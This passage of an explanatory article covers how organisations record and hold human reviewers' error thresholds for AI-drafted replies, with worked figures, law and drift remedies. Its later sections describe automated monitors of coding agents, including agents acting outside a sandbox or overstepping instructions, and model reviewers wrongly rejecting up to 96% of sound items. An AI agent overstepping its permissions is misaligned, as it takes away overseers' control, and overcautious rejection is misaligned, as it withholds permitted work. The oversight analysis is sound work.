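| 2 | 1 in 3 | 45% | 1.7% | 275 | 159 |
| 7 | 1 in 8 | 69% | 6.7% | 154 | 635 |
| 19 | 1 in 20 | 84% | 16% | 79 | 1,507 |
| 33 | 1 in 34 | 90% | 23% | 50 | 2,228 |

Someone who signs a ratio of 7 agrees to reject up to seven sound drafts to stop one more wrong one. This marginal ratio is easy to confuse with the average, which is lower. At that threshold, reviewers reject 635 sound drafts and catch 346 faults, fewer than two false rejections per fault, because most of the faults they catch are fairly easy to spot.

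The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If an escaped error is 14 times as bad as a false rejection and the company uses 7, the total cost of mistakes is only about 9% higher than it would be with the correct ratio. Managers who disagree about whether the ratio is 6 or 8 can pick either.

### If a catch rate of 69% is too low

The head of customer service may find the 154 escaped errors in the table unacceptable. Reviewers could raise the catch rate to 90% by being stricter. They would catch 104 more faults but also reject 1,593 more sound drafts, about 15 for each extra fault caught. Anyone who demands a 90% catch rate is using a ratio of 33, even if they signed a different one.

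Better discrimination reduces both kinds of mistake. Suppose the company puts the customer's contract and current tariff next to each draft, and d′ rises to 3. At a ratio of 7, the catch rate rises to 88% and the false rejection rate falls to 3.3%, so reviewers miss 61 errors and reject 317 sound drafts.

A second reviewer can also help. If two people with d′ = 2 judge independently, each keeps to the threshold for a ratio of 7, and either can reject a reply, 48 errors escape and false rejections rise to 1,227. That is about 6 extra false rejections for each extra error caught, which is within the ratio of 7, not counting the second reviewer's time. If their impressions correlate at 0.5, 82 errors escape. The company might therefore reserve the second check for replies in which an error would do the most harm.

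### Examples on both sides of the limit

Reviewers can't aim for a criterion of 0.5, and few can tell a 1-in-8 chance of a fault from a 1-in-12 chance, so they need examples. Factories that inspect paint, plastics or fabric by eye use limit samples, which are real parts or photographs that show the worst acceptable scratch and the mildest unacceptable one. The supplier and the customer usually sign and date them, and replace them when the colours fade. Inspectors can then compare a part with both samples instead of remembering what counts as a "slight" scratch.

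The energy supplier can find its own boundary examples by checking the kinds of draft that make reviewers hesitate. Suppose specialists check 200 drafts that quote a price without a date, on tariffs that changed during the past year, and find that 44 (22%) are wrong. That is well above 1 in 8 (12.5%), so reviewers should reject such drafts. If the specialists check 200 drafts that paraphrase a contract clause and give its number, and only 10 (5%) are wrong, reviewers should pass such drafts unless something else looks suspicious. Paired examples work best when they are alike in most other respects, so that reviewers can see which difference matters.

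Some standards have no outside answer to check decisions against. The EDPS gives the example of toxic language, where the verdict depends on the people affected, and recommends giving overseers criteria for a good decision. Boundary examples can also help, but someone has to decide which side of the threshold each one falls on, and the record should include that person's reason.

### Severity classes and "cannot tell"

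Inspectors commonly sort defects into critical, major and minor, with a different tolerance for each. The supplier could call a wrong amount major and a spelling mistake minor. It would also need a rule for combinations, such as counting three minor defects in one draft as a major defect.

Wrong advice about a gas leak would be critical. Suppose the supplier wanted to stop any gas-leak draft that had at least a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong. With the same 5% fault rate and d′ = 2, reviewers would catch 97% of the faulty drafts but reject 43% of the sound ones. It would then make more sense for a specialist to write these replies from the start.

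A reviewer who can't tell whether a draft is right may have found nothing suspicious but had no way to check it, for example because the contract was missing. The chance of a fault is then about 5%, the same as for any other draft, which is low enough to pass. The reviewer should still mark the draft as unchecked so that nobody counts it as reviewed. If the reviewer found something suspicious and couldn't resolve it, the chance of a fault may be much higher.

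For these doubtful drafts, the supplier can work out when to ask a specialist. Measure all costs in false rejections, and let p be the chance of a fault, R the cost ratio and k the cost of asking. Passing the draft has an expected cost of pR, and rejecting it costs 1 − p. If the specialist is always right, asking is cheapest when

k/R < p < 1 − k

With R = 7 and a specialist who costs €3, half the cost of a false rejection, reviewers should ask the specialist when the chance of a fault is between 1 in 14 and 1 in 2. In the example, reviewers then send 1,285 of the 10,000 drafts to specialists. Escaped errors fall from 154 to 104 and false rejections from 635 to 64. Asking would never be worthwhile if it cost more than seven eighths as much as a false rejection.

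### How factories write down their tolerance

Buyers of manufactured goods have put their tolerance for faults in writing for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of faulty items in the sample. The standard ISO 2859-1 provides tables of sampling plans. The buyer and supplier choose an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average share of faulty items they will tolerate over a series of batches.

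For a lot of 10,000 items, the usual inspection level and an AQL of 1%, the tables give a sample of 200. The inspector accepts the lot if at most 5 of the 200 are faulty, and rejects it if 6 or more are. The binomial formula gives the chance of acceptance:

| Faulty items in the lot | Chance that the inspector accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% |

The producer's risk is the chance that the inspector rejects a good lot. Under this plan, it is about 2% for a lot exactly at the AQL. The consumer's risk is the chance that the inspector accepts a bad lot. People often set it at 10%, and under this plan a lot with about 4.6% faulty items has a 10% chance of being accepted. Both sides can look up these risks before they sign.

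Under an AQL of 1%, an accepted lot can still have more than 1% faulty items, since a lot with 2% is accepted about four times in five. To compensate, the standard includes rules for the whole series of lots. If inspectors reject two of five consecutive lots, they switch to tightened inspection, which allows at most 3 faulty items in the same sample of 200. This lowers the chance of accepting a lot with 2% faulty items to 43%.

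The energy supplier could treat every 10,000 replies it sends as a lot. At its target threshold, about 1.7% of replies would be wrong, and 87% of lots would pass the 1% plan. If the reviewers' criterion drifted from 0.5 to 1, about 2.6% would be wrong, and 57% of lots would still pass. A single sample is good at detecting a very high error rate but often misses drift of this size. Seeded cases provide a more sensitive test because they contain many more faults.

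The sampling plan sets how many faulty items a lot may contain, but the inspector still has to decide whether a scratch counts as a fault. A factory needs limit samples to guide that decision, even if it follows the sampling tables perfectly.

### A completed record

The energy supplier's record could fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject and version | AI-drafted replies about bills and tariffs. Version 3, in force since 1 June 2026; replaces version 2 of 2 February 2026 |
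| Owner | Ingrid Solheim, head of customer service |
| Threshold | Reject a draft if there is at least a 1-in-8 chance that it misstates an amount, a date or a customer's rights |
| Cost ratio | 7. An escaped error costs €42 (€30 to the customer, €12 to us); a false rejection costs €6 |
| Just outside the limit: reject | Quotes a price without a date, on a tariff that changed in the past year (44 of 200 wrong) |
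| Just inside the limit: pass | Paraphrases a contract clause and gives its number (10 of 200 wrong) |
| Severity | Critical (safety, disconnection): a specialist writes the reply. Major (amounts, dates, rights): use the threshold above. Minor (tone, spelling): correct and send, but three in one draft count as major |
| Cannot tell | No source to check against: pass and mark "unchecked". Suspicious but unresolved: enter a provisional verdict, then ask a billing specialist |
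| Expected rates | 5% of drafts wrong, d′ = 2: catch rate 69%, false rejection rate 7% |
| Measured rates, June–August 2026 | 204 of 300 seeded faults rejected (68%); 45 of 600 sound seeds rejected (7.5%); d′ = 1.91, c = 0.49 |
| Revise if | The model or its instructions change; the share of wrong drafts leaves the range 3–7%; reviewers catch fewer than 190 of 300 seeded faults; a new kind of fault appears. In any case by 1 June 2027 |

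The provisional verdict keeps the measured rates comparable with the expected ones, which assume that reviewers decide alone. A team with a true catch rate of 69% would catch fewer than 190 of the 300 seeds by chance in only about 1 audit in 80.

If the model improved until only 2.5% of drafts were wrong, the cost ratio of 7 and the 1-in-8 rule could stay, but the expected catch rate would fall to 56%. If the record gave only a target catch rate, reviewers trying to meet it would reject more sound drafts than the owner had agreed to. With only the cost ratio on record, there would be no expected catch rate to compare with an audit.

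### Why the record needs versions

Reviewers discover new criteria as they see new outputs, so the first version of the record will be incomplete. Suppose that under version 2, the supplier's reviewers had to reject every price without a date. Specialists then checked 200 undated prices on tariffs that had not changed for a year and found only 4 errors. If 10,000 drafts include 300 such prices, rejecting them all stops about 6 errors and causes about 294 false rejections, or 49 for each error stopped. Version 3 therefore limits the rule to tariffs that changed recently.

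Without a dated version of the threshold, a manager might see the rejection rate fall by up to 3 percentage points in June and credit the model. The note on what changed also makes it easier to tell whether reviewers had a good reason to relax the threshold.

When the criteria change, the team also has to recheck the expected answers for its seeded cases. An undated price that counted as a fault under version 2 may be acceptable under version 3. If the team kept the old answer, reviewers who correctly applied the new rule would appear to have missed a fault.

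### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The energy supplier's drafts would probably not count as high-risk. The oversight rule, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

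High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, and the organisations that provide or use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. An unofficial guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, interprets this duty as covering overrides. Even a complete log of overrides wouldn't show how much evidence the overseers required.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also calls for Commission guidelines on the oversight and logging rules.

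The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. It contains no equivalent rule for the person who oversees the system, so a company could document the AI's error rates precisely without knowing anything about its overseers' error rates.

In the UK, by contrast, rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 permit more fully automated decisions about people, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The rules require safeguards when a decision has a significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. Draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what counts as meaningful. The reviewer must assess the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the training and authority to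 change the result. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. An employer therefore couldn't use acceptance sampling to show that a person was involved in the decisions outside the sample.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case much like an unrecorded stopping point. A recruitment tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all of the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also found that employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on such scores. A written rule on what to read for each red candidate, and measurements of whether managers follow it, would give an employer some evidence to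 show.

The ICO recommends recording how a person was involved in a decision, but does not require organisations to state their tolerance for error. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that organisations track how often human reviewers change automated decisions that people challenge, since frequent changes may point to a problem with the system. This guidance is still a draft, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice.

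Thresholds do appear in newer material on AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator said it expected approval thresholds proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data. But an approval threshold determines which actions need a person's consent, not how much doubt should lead that person to refuse.

The EDPS paper comes closest to recommending a recorded threshold, though it disclaims any legal interpretation. It recommends telling overseers the purpose of their task and, depending on the context, whether to watch especially for false positives or false negatives. For example, a false fraud alert annoys a bank customer, while a missed breast cancer can kill. It also warns that many organisations give no clear instructions on when to intervene. In Poland, a system sorted job seekers into three groups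 between 2014 and 2019, and the advisers who could override it lacked clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An instruction to watch for false negatives would have told those advisers which kind of error to look for, but not the point at which to override the system.

None of these laws or guidance documents requires an organisation to state its reviewers' threshold. An organisation can train reviewers, give them the power to override, keep logs and record every intervention without deciding how many errors it is willing to let through.

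### Do written thresholds waste expert judgment?

Experts may object that a uniform rule replaces their judgment with a cruder one, and there is evidence for this. In the study of radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia, a simulated single cut-off for everyone gave slightly worse results than letting each radiologist choose their own.

That result is a reason not to give every reviewer the same cut-off or rejection rate, but they can share a cost ratio, which allows for differences in skill. Suppose the right rejection rate at the energy supplier is 7.6% for a reviewer with d′ = 3 and 9.8% for a colleague with d′ = 2, and a manager makes both reject 9.8%. The better reviewer would catch about 20 more faults in 10,000 drafts but reject about 200 more sound ones. If a missed fault is as bad as 10 false rejections, the extra strictness would do more harm than good.

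A billing specialist knows more than the head of customer service about whether a draft is likely to be wrong, but not about how much harm to customers the company should accept to save an hour of rewriting. When specialists set their own thresholds, they answer both questions, and nobody can see how they answered the second.

The objection is stronger for unusual cases, where a boundary example may mislead. The record should let experts depart from an example if they write down why. If specialists later check 30 such departures and find the reviewers were right in 24, the example probably needs to change. A list of examples can also narrow what reviewers look for, so the instructions should require them to send back any draft with a serious fault, even if no example covers it.

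## How to keep a threshold from drifting

Reviewers can drift away from a written threshold as easily as from an unwritten one. Researchers have tried many remedies, mostly to counter the laxity that sets in when faults are rare. Several make reviewers stricter, but few make them better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Greater strictness helps a team that has become laxer than its recorded threshold, but it would only make a team already at the right threshold reject more good work.

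### Bursts of frequent faults

A burst is a short run of items in which faults are common and reviewers learn after each decision whether they were right. Bursts are meant to make reviewers adopt a stricter threshold and keep it when they return to ordinary work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the first test, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of luggage. Participants judged 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained targets, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained targets. The share of targets they missed was no higher in the ordinary images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity was about the same. Bursts also made people stricter in two later studies, one with airport baggage screeners and one with cytologists (who look for abnormal cells under a microscope), and in those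 studies sensitivity rose too.

The bursts took up 29% of the images that participants judged, and it is unclear how often a team would have to repeat them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect lasts for a few dozen items. But in *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people judged skin lesions in blocks of 80, and those who had just finished a block with feedback and many cancers stayed stricter throughout the next block. The effect showed no sign of fading even when a day or more passed between blocks. The shifts were modest, and hardly any of the participants were dermatologists.

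Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, so the feedback seems essential. But it should be given only during the bursts, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes people even laxer when faults are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals looking for rare fake identity cards, likewise found no support for feedback as a remedy. It also points out that nobody could give such feedback on live work, since anyone who knew the right answer would not need a screener.

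Misleading feedback can also make people stricter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants they had missed a target in 20% of the images they had correctly passed. The participants then caught more targets and raised more false alarms. An employer who did this would be deceiving staff about their own work, giving them good reason to distrust every later audit.

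### Extra seeded cases

A large number of seeded cases can move the threshold that a few would only measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether many seeded cases could replace the second reader. Participants, mostly students, searched noisy images for a letter in one experiment and for a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour in the other. Targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images.

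In double screening, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person judged each image and used the time saved to judge extra images that always contained a target. Participants received feedback on these catch trials, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. They knew about the catch trials, because a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

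With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. The evidence that people caught more targets was weaker, at odds of about 9 to 1. With the letters, which were easier to tell from the background, sensitivity may have risen slightly. People searched for 22.8 seconds before declaring an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double screening, so their stopping point had moved as well. The researchers had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but recommended against one.

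Only seven pairs of first readers took part in each experiment. The decision rules also differed. With catch trials, either of two further reviewers could confirm a finding, which by itself would increase both catches and false alarms. The experiments therefore show that catch trials combined with this rule did not beat double screening, but they don't show what effect the extra cases had on their own.

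Shifting a threshold this way takes far more seeds than measuring it. The experiment needed about 71 extra images for every 100 ordinary ones. To raise faults from 5% to 20% of what its reviewers see, the energy supplier would have to add 1,875 faulty drafts to every 10,000. The added faults would also have to resemble the real ones. In earlier experiments, people looking for tools found a rare tool more often when other tools were common, but including a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

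### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airports have used a form of seeding called threat image projection for more than two decades. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. This method measures the catch rate, gives screeners feedback and makes threats seem more common, without requiring extra bags.

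It is difficult to show that projected images help screeners find real threats, because there are too few real bombs to measure how often screeners catch them. Peltier and Becker cite a 95% miss rate for US airport screening from undercover tests reported in 2015. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they cannot show whether projected images work. A better test would randomly vary the number of projected images between checkpoints, then send the same hidden test objects through every checkpoint.

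### Two readers can drift together

A second reader can catch what the first missed, but the gain may be small. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, pairs who searched the same images missed as many rare targets as the better searcher in each pair would have missed alone. Results from real breast screening are more favourable. A review by Taylor and Potts (2008) found that double reading with arbitration (a further opinion when two readers disagree) detected more cancers than single reading and led to slightly fewer recalls.

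Neither result shows that double reading prevents drift. In the earlier examples with two independent reviewers, 48 of 500 faults got past both reviewers when each had a criterion of 0.5, and 125 did when each had a criterion of 1.0. That is 2.6 times as many, compared with 1.6 times as many for a single reviewer who drifts equally far. A second reader protects well against one careless colleague, but much less well against a rumour, deadline or machine recommendation that affects the whole team.

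### Training reviewers, and choosing them

Exam boards hold standardisation meetings, where markers score the same scripts and discuss the differences. Weigle (1998) studied 16 markers of English essays before and after training. Before training, the new markers were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made them more consistent, but markers still differed in severity. Lumley and McNamara (1995), who studied a speaking test over about 20 months, concluded that the effects of training might not last long. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004) gave groups of experienced examiners in England different kinds of meeting, or none, and found no significant difference in how reliably they marked.

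These findings suggest that calibration sessions help newcomers most and need repeating. A monthly one-hour session for ten reviewers takes 120 reviewer-hours a year. Reviewers should judge the examples independently before any discussion, then compare their decisions with the recorded boundary examples. Otherwise the session may move everyone to the most senior person's threshold. This advice is a reasonable inference, but the three studies did not test it.

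Peltier and Becker propose selecting reviewers instead. They gave 141 students a search task with targets in 10% of the images, and tests of memory, attention and personality. Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well people found rare targets. One of the best predictors was a short search test with targets in half of the images, which an employer could run in minutes. People who did well also searched longer before giving up, and did not simply raise more false alarms. The task was finding a letter T among similar shapes, so an employer would need to check that the test also predicts performance on documents. A reviewer who searches long enough at first can also still drift toward stopping too soon.

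### Fewer items, and better-chosen ones

American cytology has had a legal limit on caseload since 1988, when Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments after press reports of overworked laboratories. Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and each laboratory must set individual limits based on performance. The limit was a response to this scandal and was not based on a trial, so we do not know how many errors it prevents.

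An organisation that generates its own review queue with AI can generate less, but some offices, such as patent offices, must accept work from anyone. For these, Naito proposes a cap based on the length and complexity of submissions. Software would count features such as claims, pages and references, and admit only as much as reviewers can examine properly. Applicants who exceeded the cap would have to wait. In Naito's simulation, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only increasing review capacity, but in most runs the advantage disappeared if the effect on the load wore off within about six years. The simulation's growth rates were assumed, and nobody has tried the scheme. Its main drawback is delay, which could be serious for an applicant with an urgent and legitimate case.

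Stronger evidence supports choosing which items people review. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. False positives were about as common in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's risk scores and marks, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the choice of cases.

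Having reviewers read only selected drafts can reduce both missed faults and wrongful rejections. Suppose the energy supplier screens 10,000 drafts with the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 1,928, and 22% of the flagged drafts are faulty. If reviewers read only the flagged drafts and apply the cost ratio of 7, they reject 381 sound drafts, and 118 faulty ones get through. If they read all 10,000 without the classifier, they reject 635 sound drafts, and 154 faulty ones get through. Reading the 8,072 unflagged drafts as well would catch about 29 more faulty ones, or one for every 275 read. The supplier should still have people read a random sample of the unflagged drafts, because otherwise it would never learn that the classifier had begun to miss more faults.

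### A yes or no instead of a score

People may also use an AI's judgment better when they see less of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists to approve or refuse real loan applications whose outcomes were known. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

| AI signal shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
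| None | 68% |
| Full score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50 were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The simpler message may work by grouping cases. A specialist who distrusts the AI might refuse an applicant with a score of 55, although approval is the better choice given that score. If the specialist sees only "above 50", that applicant looks the same as one who scored 90, and the specialist is more likely to approve both.

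The results for 30 and 70 show that the cut-off has to be right. Fifty was best here because participants earned the same bonus for each correct approval or refusal. If a bad loan did three times as much harm as refusing a good customer, the same reasoning would put the cut-off at 75. The energy supplier, with its ratio of 7, should flag drafts with at least a 1-in-8 chance of a fault.

The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. A reviewer who does have such information needs to know whether the AI was nearly certain or almost undecided, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't include this. Ten decisions per condition are also too few to show whether the benefit lasts or whether the specialists' thresholds would drift over months.

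### A model in place of the human approver

An organisation can also have a model make the decision instead of a person. Fatigue does not affect a model's decisions, and its owner can record which version made each one. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 testers blocked only 143 of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, at the same rate in long and short sessions.

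Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

As with the testers, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a blocked action, but not how many of those blocks were correct. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, so a person makes the final decision in a session where something may well be wrong.

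Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

OpenAI uses a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that reviews whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The coding agent found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The user therefore sees three prompts instead of 720,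 each about an action the reviewer has already denied.

Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and approved 99.1% of real requests. A criterion calculated from these two figures would be unreliable, because invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security, and report that more powerful models made better decisions in their tests. Replacing the reviewing model could therefore change both the system's sensitivity and its threshold.

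### An automated reviewer's threshold can move too

The five model reviewers tested by Chen and colleagues caught nearly all of the faulty recommendations, but as a group they became stricter when the attached account of the checking grew more detailed. The 4,551 judgments, on restaurant recommendations for 19 customer requests, also show large differences between the models. Without labels on the evidence, the false rejection rates were:

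| Reviewer | No account | Most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 | 22% and 26% (order not given) | 30% and 37% |

At a false rejection rate of 96%, a person would have to sort out 9,120 of the 9,500 sound items in the 10,000-item queue. The three more susceptible models are smaller and openly available, but the study's five models are too few to show what makes a reviewer robust.

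Without labels, reviewers could not tell which restaurant a customer review described, and they gave this as the reason for about 60% of their false rejections. Labelling each review removed that complaint and cut Qwen's false rejection rate with the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But even with labels, the rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account grew longer. Qwen's stated confidence was no help in spotting these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

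These results cover only faults whose evidence was on the screen, but they show that recording the reviewing model's version is not enough. An unchanged reviewer may become stricter if an update makes the model that produces the work write longer accounts. The team should therefore also record the format of the reviewer's input, and rerun a fixed set of faulty and sound items whenever either model, the instructions or that format changes. Chen and colleagues also suggest removing or shortening the account before the reviewer sees it. With unlabelled evidence, replacing a detailed account with a short one lowered the five models' pooled false rejection rate from 60% to 50%, and removing the account lowered it to 39%.

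### When an audit falls outside its limits

Whatever remedy is in place, someone still has to respond when drift occurs. Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole. Factories and laboratories have long used control limits, temporary permits and checks of past work, but applying them to a reviewer's threshold is a proposal. The figures in the plan are examples.

A control limit marks how far a measurement can move before someone must investigate. At its recorded threshold, the energy supplier expects reviewers to reject about 207 of 300 seeded faults and 40 of 600 seeded sound items. It could set limits of 190 to 225 rejections for the faults and 27 to 54 for the sound items. Even if nothing had changed, about one audit in 20 would have a count outside these limits by chance.

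| Faults rejected | Sound items rejected | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 190 | Below 27 | Laxer threshold | Review the boundary examples; consider a burst |
| Below 190 | 27 to 54 | Unclear, perhaps early stopping | Check reading times; add seeds |
| Below 190 | Above 54 | Lower sensitivity | Improve the information or training |
| Above 225 | Above 54 | Stricter threshold | Review the boundary examples and the workload |

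An audit would have about a 96% chance of crossing a limit if the criterion drifted from 0.5 to 0.75, but only about a 30% chance if it drifted to 0.6. The supplier should therefore compare every audit with the recorded rates, not with the previous audit. If the criterion rises by 0.1 each quarter, consecutive audits look almost the same, but after a year escaped errors have grown from 154 to 230 per 10,000 drafts.

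### Relaxing the threshold on purpose

A growing queue may justify a laxer threshold, but the person who signed the cost ratio should make that decision. Manufacturers handle similar cases with a deviation permit, which allows a departure from the specification for a limited quantity or time. At the energy supplier, the team leader could request a permit and the head of customer service could grant it.

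Suppose a tariff change doubles the number of drafts, and the head of customer service lowers the ratio from 7 to 4. That would be correct if the staff shortage had raised the cost of a false rejection from €6 to €10.50. Per 10,000 drafts, reviewers would reject 330 fewer and let 52 more errors through. This would save rewriting time, but reviewers would still have to read every draft. To save reading time, the supplier would have to let a low-risk class of replies go out unread, which changes the stopping point. The permit should specify whether it relaxes the ratio or the stopping point.

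The entry might read: "Ratio 4 instead of 7 for tariff replies, 5 to 18 October 2026, because the queue has doubled. Expected effect: 52 more escaped errors per 10,000 drafts. Approved by Ingrid Solheim." The old ratio would return automatically on 19 October. An extension would need a new signature and current error figures. After two extensions, the owner would have to end the exception or issue a new version of the record. An expiry date alone is not enough, as NASA's repeated waivers before the Challenger accident show.

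### Rechecking what has already gone out

If an audit finds unauthorised drift, some of the items passed since the last satisfactory audit may need to be reviewed again. Similarly, ISO 9001 requires an organisation that finds a measuring device unfit for use to determine whether its earlier measurements are still valid. American cytology laboratories must re-examine a patient's available negative slides from the previous five years when a new slide shows a serious abnormality.

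Rereading every passed draft takes a lot of work. If the criterion has drifted from 0.5 to 1.0, reviewers have passed 9,534 of 10,000 drafts, including 96 faulty ones they would have rejected before, or about one in 99. If they had also rated how suspicious each draft looked, the supplier could reread only the 515 that fall between the two thresholds and find one of these faults in about every five drafts. Real ratings would be less precise, but even rough ones would shorten the search considerably.

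The supplier should start with replies where a customer can still avoid a loss, such as those that gave a wrong deadline. Someone other than the original reviewer should reread them without seeing the first verdict, which could sway the second reviewer as a machine's recommendation can. Errors that escaped under a permit differ because the head of customer service accepted them in advance. The affected customers never agreed to that risk, so the permit should also state whether staff will recheck those replies once the queue has cleared.
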